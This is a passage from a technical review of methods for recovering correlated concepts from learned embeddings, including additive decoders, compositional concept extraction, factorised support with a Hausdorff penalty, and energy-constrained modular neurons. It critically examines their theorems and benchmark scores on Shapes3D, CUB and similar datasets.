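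Leemann and colleagues blame the embeddings. Their VAEs reproduced the background well but blurred the arm and the object, so the embeddings may not have contained the information about them. Training for 800,000 steps instead of 300,000 didn't fix the blurring. They suspect the causes were the small image size and an architecture reused unchanged from Shapes3D.

The explanation is plausible, because all the scores are low and no choice of directions can restore missing information. Shared pixels could also have contributed, since both joints move the same arm. For the β-VAE with correlated joint angles, IMA raised the score from 0.300 to 0.337 and DMA lowered it to 0.278, but the standard errors are 0.03 to 0.05. DMA also failed to help with background and object colour, which mostly affect different pixels, so shared pixels cannot be the only cause.

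### Birds and annotated attributes

The most realistic test used CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Leemann and colleagues trained a ResNet50 that classified about 77% of test images correctly by species, then looked for 30 directions in its 512-dimensional embedding.

CUB has no true concept values, but it describes each species by 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The researchers averaged each direction's scores over the images of a species and computed the rank correlation of these averages with every attribute. They treated the positive and negative sides of a direction separately, because a direction running from black to white covers two attributes. They then matched each side to the attribute with the highest correlation.

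DMA's 30 directions had an average correlation of 0.559 with their matches, and IMA's had 0.535. PCA reached 0.440 and ICA 0.390, hardly better than random directions. Two earlier discovery methods without identifiability guarantees came close to DMA. ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts sufficient to explain a model's predictions, scored 0.545, and ACE, which clusters the embeddings of image segments, scored 0.527. PCA's single best direction scored higher than DMA's, at 0.789 against 0.701.

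The result shows that DMA can find directions people can name, but it is weak evidence that DMA separates correlated concepts. Choosing the best of 312 attributes raises the score of any direction, even a random one, and several directions can also match the same attribute.

Above all, the score doesn't penalise mixing attributes. Suppose white wings and white bellies have a correlation of 0.8 across species. A direction that adds the two would have a correlation of 0.95 with each, and would pass as an excellent match for "white wings". Detecting the mixing would require checking how the direction responds when only one of the two attributes is present.

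Mueller and colleagues criticise the usual practice of testing features in isolation for a similar reason. When they tested several concepts together in language models, each feature typically responded to only one concept, but changing one feature often affected many concepts.

### Later tests

There seem to be no published replications of these experiments, and no applications of DMA or IMA to large pretrained encoders such as CLIP or DINO. Research on correlated concepts in classifiers has taken other approaches. Erogullari and colleagues, for example, worked with VGG16 and ResNet18 classifiers and relied on labelled attributes.

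*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) treats disjoint pixels as the strictest of several possible conditions. One of the weaker conditions allows two concepts to share pixels, as long as neither affects all the pixels the other affects. This allows for shadows, reflections and partial occlusion. The paper's theorems don't require concepts to be statistically independent, but they are about models that generate images, so they don't directly justify searching an existing encoder for concepts.

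The closest later experiment is in *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026). *DSReg* starts with an encoder that learns to predict the embedding of the next video frame while keeping its embeddings Gaussian. If the true concepts are independent and Gaussian, such an encoder can recover them up to a rotation. ICA cannot find that rotation, so DSReg looks for the rotation in which each output affects as few pixels as possible.

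DSReg takes groups of images with similar embeddings and uses regression to estimate how the pixels change with the embedding. It does not use the encoder's gradients, so an encoder that overreacts to unrealistic noise is less of a problem for it than for DMA.

Its theorem requires each concept to affect a different set of pixels, but the sets may overlap, or one may contain another. This allows lighting that affects the whole picture alongside a concept that affects only part of it. A concept's set includes every pixel it affects in any image, so two objects that can each appear anywhere could have identical sets, even if they never overlap in a single picture. DMA permits this case. The theorem also rules out effects that cancel when concepts are mixed, as in the earlier example where the pumpkin's brightness and the lighting add up.

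On Shapes3D with independent Gaussian concepts, DSReg raised the DCI score from 0.298 to 0.901, averaged over 20 runs. This is only slightly higher than DMA's 0.857 on DIP-VAE-I with uncorrelated concepts, but that VAE's latents already scored 0.868. DSReg's encoder also learned from pairs of consecutive frames, which the VAEs did not have. The gain was much smaller on dSprites, where the encoder retained only about half of the variation in the concepts.

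Zheng and colleagues also tested correlated concepts, using scenes they rendered themselves. They made pairs of concepts vary together during training and evaluated the result on balanced data. The rotation improved recovery in every setting, over five runs.

But unlike DMA, DSReg can never recover two correlated concepts exactly, because it whitens the embedding and then only rotates it, as ICA does. It can still come close when the correlation is moderate.

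Zheng and colleagues suggest applying IMA's orthogonality condition to the same regression estimates, but have not tested this. Testing it would show how much of IMA's weakness on trained models comes from noisy encoder gradients.

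## Can assumptions about how scenes and embeddings are composed separate concepts?

DMA and IMA describe how concepts change pixels. Other assumptions describe how the parts of a picture or an embedding fit together, and they also allow concepts to depend on each other. Most methods based on these assumptions train a new model. Of the methods below, only Compositional Concept Extraction searches the embeddings of an existing model.

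### Images as sums of parts

On a black background, a picture of two balls is the sum of two pictures with one ball each. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, turn this into an assumption about the decoder, the function that produces an image from the latents. A decoder is additive if the latents fall into blocks z_B and

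f(z) = Σ_B f^(B)(z_B)

For the balls, each block holds the horizontal and vertical position of one ball.

Suppose the true process is additive, the learned decoder is additive with blocks of the same sizes, and the model reconstructs every training image perfectly. Under the conditions below, each learned block then contains exactly one true block. The proof is short when there are two blocks with one latent each:

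1. Write the true concepts as functions of the learned latents, v₁(u₁, u₂) and v₂(u₁, u₂). Perfect reconstruction means that f^(1)(v₁) + f^(2)(v₂) equals the learned decoder's image.
2. The learned decoder is additive, so its mixed second derivative with respect to u₁ and u₂ is zero at every pixel.
3. By the chain rule, the same derivative of f^(1)(v₁) + f^(2)(v₂) is a weighted sum of four vectors, the first and second derivatives of f^(1) and f^(2). The weight on the second derivative of f^(i) is ∂v_i/∂u₁ · ∂v_i/∂u₂.
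4. If the four vectors are linearly independent, every weight must be zero. Each true concept therefore depends on only one learned latent.

The proof does not depend on the concepts' probabilities, so it would hold even at a correlation of 0.99, as long as the model still reconstructs perfectly.

Lachapelle and colleagues call the condition in step 4 sufficient nonlinearity, and they expect it to hold when there are many more pixels than latents. For two balls with two coordinates each, the condition requires at least 10 pixel values, and a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288. But the condition fails for any concept that always changes the pixels in the same pattern. Suppose lighting adds the same amount u to every pixel, and w is the size of a pumpkin. A model could store u + h(w) as "lighting", for some function h, and subtract h(w) from every pixel of the pumpkin's part. The sum would stay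 the same and the decoder would still be additive, so no one could tell from the images that the lighting latent also contains the pumpkin's size.

### Which combinations must occur

The derivatives in the proof only make sense if each concept can vary a little on its own. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore require a support that is regularly closed, meaning it has no isolated points or thin lines. Any continuous distribution with a density satisfies this requirement. Concepts that co-occur perfectly fail it because their support is a line, and discrete concepts, such as the kind of animal, fail it because their support consists of isolated points.

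The argument so far also holds only locally, so a latent could represent the left ball in one region of the support and the right ball in another. The theorem excludes this by requiring a path-connected support, in which one can move between any two combinations without leaving the support. Each part's decoder must also produce different images for different latents. The additive decoder did worse when Lachapelle and colleagues disconnected the support by keeping one ball in either the lowest or the highest quarter of its range.

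The support doesn't need to contain every combination. In one test the balls moved only vertically, and the training images never showed both in the upper half at once. This is a continuous version of the cow-and-camel table with one empty cell. In the other tests the balls moved both vertically and horizontally. The second ball's position was either independent of the first ball's or limited to one of two quadrants, with the first ball's position determining which one. The scores are out of 100, averaged over 10 runs, and measure how well the learned blocks predict the true ones.

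| Test | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only, never both high | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Same models, on unseen images with both high | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Both coordinates, independent | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Both coordinates, dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

The ordinary decoder also reconstructed the images well, so good reconstruction was not enough to separate the balls. The additive decoder's remaining errors came mostly from a few bad random initialisations.

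The second row follows from another result in the paper. Once the blocks are separate, an additive decoder can correctly draw any combination of block values, as long as each value appeared in the training data. Some of those combinations make no sense, such as two balls in the same place.

### Why only blocks, and why occlusion is a problem

The theorem guarantees recovery of a block only up to an invertible transformation, because the block's decoder can undo any such transformation. The two latents for one ball may therefore store its position along tilted or curved axes.

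Smaller blocks would give a stronger guarantee, but fewer images fit them. If a fruit has brightness c and covers a share m(s) of a pixel, where s is its shape, the pixel has the value c · m(s). The mixed derivative with respect to c and s is m′(s), which is not zero at the outline. An additive decoder can therefore produce this image only if shape and colour are in the same block, and the theorem then provides no separate directions for them. The researcher also has to choose the blocks in advance, since Lachapelle and colleagues leave learning them to future work.

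Occlusion breaks the assumption between objects too. If a cow at position p covers a share m(p) of a pixel, the pixel's value is

m(p) · cow + (1 − m(p)) · grass

Moving the cow changes how much the colour of the grass affects the image, so the two effects aren't additive. They are additive if the cow stays still and only its colour and the grass's colour vary. Lachapelle and colleagues removed all images with occlusion from the tests in which the balls moved in both directions.

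Practical object-centric models, which learn a separate block of latents for each object, use masks to decide which object each pixel shows. The masks depend on all objects at once, so these decoders are not additive. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) trained an additive decoder on more realistic scenes from CLEVR, a dataset of rendered images with several simple objects. A classifier reading the resulting latents recognised 34% of shapes and 15% of colours, close to chance. With slot attention, an encoder module that assigns image regions to separate latents, the figures rose to 83% and 93%, but swapping objects between images still produced transparent, overlapping shapes. Much of the separation on CLEVR therefore came from the encoder's design, which the theorem doesn't cover.

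The theorem also doesn't apply directly to an existing classifier, whose embeddings may not allow perfect reconstruction.

### Interactions within and between objects

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues proved a related result earlier, in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023). They apply DMA's assumption to whole objects instead of single concepts, so in any one image each pixel is affected by only one object. Lachapelle and colleagues show that every decoder of this kind is additive if it is smooth enough, so occlusion is a problem here too. But additive decoders don't always meet this assumption. For example, two lamps that light the same wall fit the additive model, but both affect the same pixels.

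*Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) treats both conditions as cases of one principle, that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. The principle has several levels:

- At level 0, different objects never affect the same pixel at the same time.
- At level 1, their effects add up, as in an additive decoder.
- At level 2, all third derivatives that involve two objects vanish. The image may then also contain products z_i z_j of latents from different objects, each with a fixed weight per pixel.

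Level 2 would allow one object's brightness to scale with a lamp's strength, if both enter the image linearly. Occlusion generally still doesn't fit, because the covered share m(p) is not a linear function of the cow's position.

These results can separate two objects that nearly always occur together. For example, a cup usually stands on a saucer, but their positions satisfy the support condition if each sometimes moves slightly without the other.

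An object's colour and shape interact strongly, because the shape determines where the outline is and the colour determines what every pixel inside it looks like. The principle therefore groups them together. It would return a block for the fruit, with shape and colour mixed inside it in an unknown way.

### An assumption about the geometry of embeddings

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) work with existing embeddings and start with an example of PCA failing. In CLIP's embeddings of the CUB bird photographs, PCA found one direction whose top images showed white birds and another whose top images showed small birds. The top images for the sum of the two directions should have shown small white birds, but they did not.

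What Stein and colleagues call an attribute, such as colour, corresponds to a concept in the sense of the previous sections, and red and blue are two of its values. They represent each value by a vector R and call the vectors compositional if, for some positive weights,

R(red sphere) = w₁R(red) + w₂R(sphere)

To see when this holds, they averaged CLIP's embeddings over labelled images. The resulting vectors were roughly orthogonal for values of different concepts, such as red and sphere, but not for values of the same concept, such as red and blue. Vectors within a concept can't all be orthogonal if the data are centred and the values equally common, because they then sum to zero. PCA makes all its directions orthogonal, so it cannot represent this lack of orthogonality within a concept, whereas clustering methods usually don't enforce orthogonality between concepts.

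They also argue that orthogonality is enough, because if each vector ranks all images that have its value above all images that don't, the sum of the "red" and "sphere" vectors should rank red spheres above everything else. The proof doesn't account for images that have only one of the two values. A red sphere that scores 0.3 for "red" and 0.3 for "sphere" ranks below a red cube that scores 0.8 and 0.1, although each vector ranks its own value correctly.

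Their method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), looks for a whole subspace for each concept:

1. Start with a random low-dimensional subspace and project the embeddings onto it.
2. Group the projected embeddings into K clusters, one for each value of the concept.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and adjust the subspace to make them more distinct. The Silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters with distances between them, measures this. A second term rewards cluster centres that point in the same direction in the subspace and in the full embedding space.
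4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they converge, and keep the K cluster centres as the vectors for one concept.
5. Remove the subspace from all embeddings and start again for the next concept.

Step 5 makes the vectors of different concepts orthogonal. Step 2 lets the vectors of one concept point in any direction within their subspace.

On CLEVR images with a single object, CCE's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the labelled vectors, compared with 0.58 for PCA. On 261 bird photographs labelled with three colours and three sizes, the averages were 0.77 for CCE and 0.50 for PCA. The small white birds example overstates CCE's advantage, because PCA did slightly better on the birds when a linear model predicted combinations such as "small and white" from the scores for single values. PCA's average precision was 0.663, compared with 0.648 for CCE and 0.808 for the labelled vectors.

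### Does CCE work when concepts are correlated?

Stein and colleagues derive the two properties by assuming that all combinations of values are about equally common. They removed some of the red objects from the CLEVR images, and the more they removed, the less the recovered vector for "red" resembled the true one. They did not vary the correlation between concepts.

The objective in step 3 suggests that correlation does more damage. Take the filled cow-and-camel table, in which 96% of cows stand on grass, and suppose the encoder stores animal and ground along perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, with values of 1 and −1. With two clusters and a one-dimensional subspace, the two candidate directions compare as follows:

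- **The animal direction, d₁.** The clusters are perfectly distinct, so the Silhouette score is 1. But the average cow embedding is d₁ + 0.92d₂, whose cosine with d₁ is only 0.74. Both clusters together give 1 + 2 × 0.74 = 2.47.
- **The merged direction, d₁ + d₂.** The few cows on sand and camels on grass fall between the clusters, which lowers the Silhouette score to 0.94. But the cluster averages point along the merged direction, so the total is about 2.94.

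CCE therefore selects the merged direction. Removing that direction leaves only d₁ − d₂, so CCE would return the same sum and difference as PCA did for the fruit. If the concepts were independent, the animal direction would score 3 and CCE would select it instead. The threshold will differ in real embeddings, which have more dimensions and more clusters, but CCE's assumption about geometry doesn't prevent errors from correlation the way an assumption about pixels can.

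### Recombining latents instead of making them independent

Jung and colleagues replace independence with the requirement that swapping latents between pictures should give realistic pictures. For example, if one latent represents the animal and another the ground, the animal from one picture should look realistic on the ground from another, even if the combination is rare.

Their model has an encoder that produces K latents and a diffusion decoder, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. Training combines three losses:

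- The reconstruction loss requires the decoder to reproduce each image from its latents.
- The prior loss takes latents from two images, mixes them, decodes the mixture and asks a separate diffusion model whether the result looks realistic.
- The consistency loss encodes the mixed image again and requires its latents to match the mixture more closely than they match those of other images. Without it, the decoder could ignore the latents and draw any realistic picture.

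The rule for mixing determines what the latents represent. For properties such as colour, each latent comes from one of the two images, so the mixture always has exactly one colour. For objects, the mixture may contain any K latents from the two images, because any object can appear next to any other. A model can also apply the first rule to some latents and the second to the rest. On a version of CLEVR in four artistic styles, this combination transferred the style correctly in 96.5% of cases, while the best object-centric method did so in 12.2%.

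All three losses mattered on Shapes3D. The DCI score was 0.175 with reconstruction alone and 0.887 with all three. Applying the rule for objects to properties reduced the score to 0.127, so the researcher needs to know in advance what kind of concept to look for.

Jung and colleagues then correlated one, two or three pairs of Shapes3D concepts. The paper calls this "0.1 correlation", but its table gives 0.1 as the value of σ, and the procedure follows Roth and colleagues, so the linear correlation is about 0.94. Jung and colleagues tested no other methods in this setting, so the table below adds the scores that Roth and colleagues reported for three VAEs.

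| Correlated pairs, σ = 0.1 | Jung and colleagues | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.837 | 0.707 | 0.661 | 0.771 |
| One | 0.798 | 0.716 | 0.708 | 0.711 |
| Two | 0.806 | 0.556 | 0.572 | 0.638 |
| Three | 0.801 | 0.371 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Scores from the two papers are hard to compare because, even without correlation, β-TCVAE reached 0.771 in one and 0.613 in the other. Differences in set-up could therefore explain the lead with one correlated pair, but the lead with three pairs is too large for that.

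The result with three pairs is also the most informative about separation. A model can score 0.87 while completely mixing one pair, so a score of 0.798 with one correlated pair is weak evidence that the model separated the pair. With three pairs, every concept in Shapes3D belongs to a correlated pair. Mixing all three pairs evenly would limit the score to 0.61, and mixing two would limit it to 0.74. A score of 0.801 therefore suggests that the model kept at least two of the pairs partly separate. The evidence would be firmer if Jung and colleagues had stated that they scored the models on uncorrelated images, as Roth and colleagues did. Each correlated result also comes from only three runs.

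It is unclear why the method works so well under correlation. Jung and colleagues explain that the swapping requirement doesn't penalise correlated latents. But the model that scores realism learns from the training images, so it should rate rare combinations as less likely. In the earlier example, a fruit's shape was independent of its colour percentile among fruits of that shape. If the latents store this pair, swapping them produces images with exactly the same distribution as the training set, whereas swapping the true shape and colour produces many red bananas. Taken literally, the prior loss therefore favours the wrong solution. The good scores may be due to the architecture, or to a diffusion model that rates unusual combinations as realistic as long as each part looks right. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee.

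### Objects, backgrounds and colours compared

The approaches with a proof of identifiability work best for separate objects. They are not designed to separate an object from its own colour, which is the harder case for concept discovery. The approaches that are designed to do this have no guarantee when the object and colour are correlated.

| Assumption | Two objects | An object and its background | An object and its colour |
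|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel depends on one object | separable if they don't overlap | separable if the object's outline is fixed | one block, not separated |
| The image is a sum of parts | separable, even if their light overlaps, but not if one hides the other | separable if the object's outline is fixed | one block, not separated |
| Interaction asymmetry, level 2 | as above, and some effects may multiply | as above, and some effects may multiply | one block, not separated |
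| Orthogonal subspaces (CCE) | separable in principle, but strong correlation favours merging | same | same |
| Realistic recombination | separated with the object rule, no guarantee | separated with the property rule if every background suits every object, no guarantee | separated with the property rule if every colour suits every object, no guarantee |

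## Is it enough that every combination of concepts can occur?

Several methods replace independence with the much weaker assumption that every combination of concepts is possible, even if some, like a cow on sand, are rare. They depend only on which combinations occur, not how often.

### Factorised support

The support of a distribution is the set of concept combinations with nonzero probability. It is factorised if

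S = S₁ × S₂ × … × S_K

where S_k is the set of values that concept k can take. Independent concepts always have factorised support, because p(z) is then the product of the p(z_k) and is positive whenever every factor is. The reverse is false. In the filled cow-and-camel table all four cells are positive, yet the linear correlation is 0.92.

Two groups reached this idea separately. Roth and colleagues wanted a weaker substitute for independence that would hold whatever caused the correlation. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, had already derived it from a causal definition of separate concepts, in which concepts don't affect each other but may share hidden causes. Once those causes are fixed, the concepts vary independently, so if each concept can still take all its values, every combination is possible.

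That last condition, called positivity, is easy to violate. Foot length and height both depend on age, but no toddler has adult-sized feet, so some combinations of the two may never occur. Wang and Jordan found this problem in their own sample of celebrity photographs, where only men had moustaches or goatees.

### The Hausdorff penalty

Roth and colleagues turned the assumption into a penalty for training a VAE. For a batch of images, it works as follows:

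1. Encode the images. The resulting codes approximate the support of the latents.
2. Recombine the values, pairing every value of one latent with every value of the others. This gives the support that the codes would have if it were factorised.
3. For each recombined point, find the distance to the nearest real code.
4. Take the largest of these distances. This is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, and training tries to reduce it.

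Suppose a batch has only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1). Recombining their values adds (0, 1) and (1, 0), each at distance 1 from the nearest code, so the penalty is 1. If the batch also contains images with the codes (0, 1) and (1, 0), the penalty is 0, even if those images are rare.

The penalty can also detect mixed latents. If two concepts take the values −1 and 1 in all four combinations, correct codes form a square with sides parallel to the axes, and their penalty is 0. A model that stores the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, rotates the square by 45 degrees. Its codes are (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). Recombination produces (1.41, 1.41), which is 1.41 from the nearest code, so the penalty is above 0. PCA returned this same sum and difference for the fruit.

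With ten latents and a batch of 64 images, step 2 would create 64¹⁰ points, about 10¹⁸. Roth and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to two latents at a time and add up the results, which needs only 4,096 points per pair. By default they use 25 of the 45 possible pairs. The pairwise version requires less than full factorisation. For example, if three on/off concepts always have an even number switched on, any two of them show all four combinations of values, but the three together show only four of the eight.

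A model could bring the penalty to zero by giving every image the same code. The reconstruction loss prevents this, because the decoder could not redraw the images from identical codes. The encoder also adds noise to the codes, so shrinking them would make them harder for the decoder to tell apart. Roth and colleagues tried explicit rules to keep the codes spread out, but found no consistent benefit.

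### When does factorised support identify the concepts?

The rotated square is an instance of a general result for linear mixtures. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proved that concepts are identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift if they are bounded and every pair has factorised support. Unlike in ICA, the concepts may be correlated.

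Suppose the values of two concepts fill a square, and the first output of a linear mixture combines both concepts. That output reaches its largest value at only one corner of the square, where the second output has one value. But factorised support requires the first output's largest value to occur with every value of the second. The second output would therefore have to be constant, which is impossible because M is invertible.

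Boundedness matters because the argument relies on extreme values. Gaussian concepts can take any value, so their support is the whole plane, as is the support of any invertible mixture of them.

This argument doesn't require uncorrelated scores, so the limit on PCA and ICA doesn't apply. If an existing encoder satisfies e = Dz, one could search for the M whose outputs have the smallest Hausdorff penalty. But this would still give the wrong answer in the earlier fruit example, where colour was 0.6 times shape plus 0.8 times an independent part. If shape and the independent part both range from −1 to 1, the longest fruit have colours between −0.2 and 1.4, and the roundest between −1.4 and 0.2. Shape and colour therefore don't have factorised support, but shape and the independent part do, so the method would return the independent part instead of colour, as ICA does.

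Nonlinear mixing is a harder problem. Independence implies factorised support, so every false solution that satisfies independence also satisfies this weaker condition, including the colour percentile among fruits of the same shape. Factorised support also allows other false solutions. For example, smoothly stirring the inside of a square while holding its edges still mixes the two concepts but leaves the support unchanged.

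Ahuja and colleagues exclude such solutions by assuming that the process g, which turns concepts into pixels, is a polynomial. They also require the learned decoder to be a polynomial of the same degree and to reconstruct every image perfectly. For example, with one concept z and a decoder of degree 2, the image contains terms up to z². If the learned latent were quadratic in z, its square would contain z⁴, which no image has. The latent must therefore be linear in z, and the corner argument then completes the proof.

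The full theorem adds several conditions. Different combinations must give different images, and there must be at least as many pixels as polynomial terms. The support must have an interior, which excludes concepts that take only a few separate values, such as the kind of animal. All values close to each concept's minimum and maximum must occur. The polynomial condition is probably the least realistic for photographs, since a pixel changes abruptly when the edge of a cow moves across it.

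The experiments used simulated data with 200 observed values and six or ten concepts. Ahuja and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, then kept it fixed and searched for a matrix that minimised the Hausdorff penalty. The score is the average correlation between recovered and true concepts, out of 100. It was 91 to 99 when the concepts were independent and uniform, but only 59 to 73 when they influenced each other in ways that broke factorised support.

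ICA could in principle have handled the independent concepts too, so the more relevant test is the one with correlated uniform concepts, for which Ahuja and colleagues also report high scores. Their experiments with pictures of two balls relied on interventions, a kind of extra data, and did not test factorised support.

### Results on the standard datasets

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models with and without the penalty. The table gives median DCI scores on uncorrelated test images, each from at least ten runs. The correlated pairs have σ = 0.1. In the last column, one concept is correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2, which they call a shared confounder.

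| Dataset and model | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | Shared confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: β-VAE | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.556 | 0.371 | 0.380 |
| Shapes3D: penalty without the prior | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.560 | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| Shapes3D: β-VAE with penalty | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.479 | 0.635 |
| dSprites: β-VAE | 0.322 | 0.095 | 0.075 | – | 0.114 |
| dSprites: β-VAE with penalty | 0.499 | 0.197 | 0.173 | – | 0.158 |
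| MPI3D: β-VAE | 0.256 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| MPI3D: β-VAE with penalty | 0.328 | 0.284 | 0.280 | 0.143 | 0.161 |

Adding the penalty to the β-VAE raised the median score in every setting. On Shapes3D without correlation, at least a quarter of the runs reached a perfect score. The penalty also improved the β-TCVAE in every setting, for example from 0.499 to 0.615 on Shapes3D with a shared confounder. It adds little computing time, with each pass through the data taking 60 seconds, compared with 52 for a β-VAE and 96 for FactorVAE.

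The absolute scores on dSprites and MPI3D remain low. The largest relative gain was about 140%, when the β-TCVAE's score on dSprites with two correlated pairs rose from 0.114 to 0.278, which still indicates heavy mixing. On MPI3D, tuning reduced the weight of the VAE's prior to zero, so the best model used only reconstruction and the penalty.

The size of the gain also depends on which concepts are correlated. The score rose from 0.380 to 0.635 when wall colour was the concept correlated with all the others. When Roth and colleagues used object shape instead, it rose from 0.468 to 0.597.

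The Shapes3D scores do not show that the β-VAE with the penalty separated the correlated concepts. A model that evenly mixes one, two or three correlated pairs can still score up to 0.87, 0.74 or 0.61, respectively. This β-VAE scored 0.809, 0.676 and 0.479, so it could have mixed every correlated pair evenly and still reached those scores.

The penalty may have helped mainly with the other concepts. Shapes3D has 15 pairs of concepts, and correlating one pair leaves the other 14 uncorrelated, with every combination well represented. The large gain when no concepts were correlated fits this explanation. In Roth and colleagues' example images, the penalty separated some correlated concepts that the β-VAE had mixed, but the images came from the best of ten runs.

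The comparison also used well-tuned hyperparameters for every method, but tuning them is difficult without true concept values. Roth and colleagues suggest choosing between models by their penalty on the training images. This penalty tracked the DCI score on test images, but less closely when the training correlations were strong.

### How rare is too rare?

A combination belongs to the support whether it appears in one image out of ten or one in a billion, but a batch of 64 images can miss the rare ones. In the filled cow-and-camel table, 2% of images show a cow on sand and 2% show a camel on grass, so only about half of all batches contain both. In the other batches, the penalty counts against the correct codes.

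The next table compares correct codes with the rotated ones, which store the sum and difference. Each concept is coded as −1 or 1, and the two common combinations are equally frequent. The penalties are averages over random batches of 64.

| Share of each rare combination | Batches with all four combinations | Penalty, correct codes | Penalty, rotated codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 0.95 | 1.31 |
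| 1% | 22% | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1.97 | 0.32 |

The correct codes still have the lower penalty at 2%, but the rotated codes have it at 1%, even though the support of the true concepts is factorised in every row. The rotated codes start to have the lower penalty at about 1.5% with ordinary distances and at about 2% with squared distances, which Roth and colleagues' sample code uses.

A larger batch would contain more of the rare images, but doubling its size means computing eight times as many distances. The penalty also depends on the single worst point, so it is sensitive to outliers. Using the average distance instead of the largest would reduce this sensitivity, but the change lowered the score on Shapes3D from 0.769 to 0.611 without correlation and from 0.559 to 0.335 with one correlated pair.

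Roth and colleagues' own tests with correlated pairs lie far beyond the tipping point. At σ = 0.1, the formula makes the far corner of the grid about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a point on the diagonal. Training used 300,000 batches of 64, or about 19 million images, which covered a band along the diagonal and almost certainly never included that corner.

Rotating the codes by 45 degrees turns such a band into a long, narrow rectangle parallel to the axes, whose support is almost factorised. If both concepts range from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.3, the penalty is 0.49 for the correct codes and 0.15 for the rotated ones. For a strongly correlated pair, the penalty is therefore lower for the mixture that PCA finds than for the correct codes. This could explain why the scores stayed below the limits for mixed pairs.

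Combinations that never occur cause the same problem, and in this case more data cannot help. If cows never appear on sand but camels appear on both kinds of ground, the penalty is 2 for the correct codes and 1.41 for the rotated ones. Additive decoders, however, can handle some missing combinations.

### When do concepts get their own neurons?

The methods so far impose a condition on the support by design. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that a related condition can arise from ordinary constraints on a network. They studied linear autoencoders that keep neuron activity nonnegative and minimize energy use, measured by the squares of the activities and weights. ReLU activations and weight decay impose similar constraints in standard networks.

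The reason lies in the bias, the constant that keeps a neuron's activity from falling below zero. Take two concepts, s₁ and s₂, with mean 0 and values from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons each need a bias of 1. A mixed neuron that stores s₁ + s₂ needs a bias b large enough to offset the lowest sum in the data. The average squared activities are:

- **Separate neurons:** Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) + 2
- **Mixed neuron:** Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) + 2Cov(s₁, s₂) + b²

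Suppose the concepts are uncorrelated. If both sometimes reach −1 in the same image, b is 2 and b² is 4, so separate neurons are more efficient. If their sum never falls below −1.2, b² is 1.44 and mixing is more efficient.

Positive correlation lowers the loss for a neuron that encodes the difference, s₁ − s₂, because its covariance term is negative. But if all four extreme combinations occur, its b² is still 4. The covariance cannot exceed 1, and reaches 1 only when the concepts always coincide, so separate neurons still have a lower loss. For the cows and camels, coded as −1 and 1, mixing gives a loss of 4 − 1.84 = 2.16, compared with 2 for separate neurons.

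Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition for any number of concepts. Centre each concept and, if necessary, flip its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. Build a matrix F with the squared minima on the diagonal and the negative covariances elsewhere. The optimal network gives every concept its own neurons if and only if the convex hull of the data encloses the set

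yᵀF⁻¹y = 1

In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points, and the set it must enclose is usually an ellipse. For two uncorrelated concepts that range from −1 to 1, that set is a circle of radius 1. Data that fill the square enclose the circle and leave space at the corners. One could cut a right triangle with legs of up to 0.59 from each corner before the rubber band crossed the circle. Full factorised support is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

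With a covariance of c, the ellipse extends √(1 + c) towards the two rare corners. For the cows and camels this is 1.39, and the corners are at 1.41. Correlation alone doesn't force mixing, but the stronger it is, the rarer these combinations become and the closer the data must come to them to avoid mixing.

In simulations, removing a single data point switched the best solution from separate to mixed neurons. The condition also predicted which randomly generated datasets would lead to mixing, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

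The theorem covers only linear autoencoders, so Dorrell and colleagues tested its broad prediction on nonlinear networks. One network saw a 9 × 9 image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained it and where in the region it was. They altered the training data in three ways:

- removing combinations from one corner of the grid of values
- removing combinations along the diagonals, starting from the centre
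- adding copies of combinations on a diagonal, which correlates the two concepts but keeps every combination

At the same level of statistical dependence, removing a corner caused much more mixing than the other two changes. Mixing was measured by what each neuron revealed about one concept when all the others were known. Otherwise, a neuron that stores only the animal would seem to store the ground as well. Losing one corner combination did no harm, but losing more produced mixed neurons. Without the constraints on activity and energy, neurons mixed the two concepts even when the concepts were independent.

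The image experiment used 12,288 pictures from Isaac3D, a synthetic dataset, with six varying concepts. The model was a quantised autoencoder, which limits each of its 12 latents to ten values and strongly penalises large weights. Its design is similar to the energy constraints but not identical. Removing corners again did more damage than correlating the concepts or removing combinations from the centre.

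These results explain when training might separate correlated concepts, but they don't provide a way to find concepts in a network that has mixed them. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives even the rarest image full influence over the bias. Dorrell and colleagues show what can happen without this assumption, using four points at the corners of a square, one of which has a probability of 1%. When errors were penalized heavily enough, the network reproduced all four points and kept the concepts separate. With a lower penalty, it reconstructed the rare point poorly and mixed the concepts.

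## Do sparse autoencoders separate concepts that occur together?

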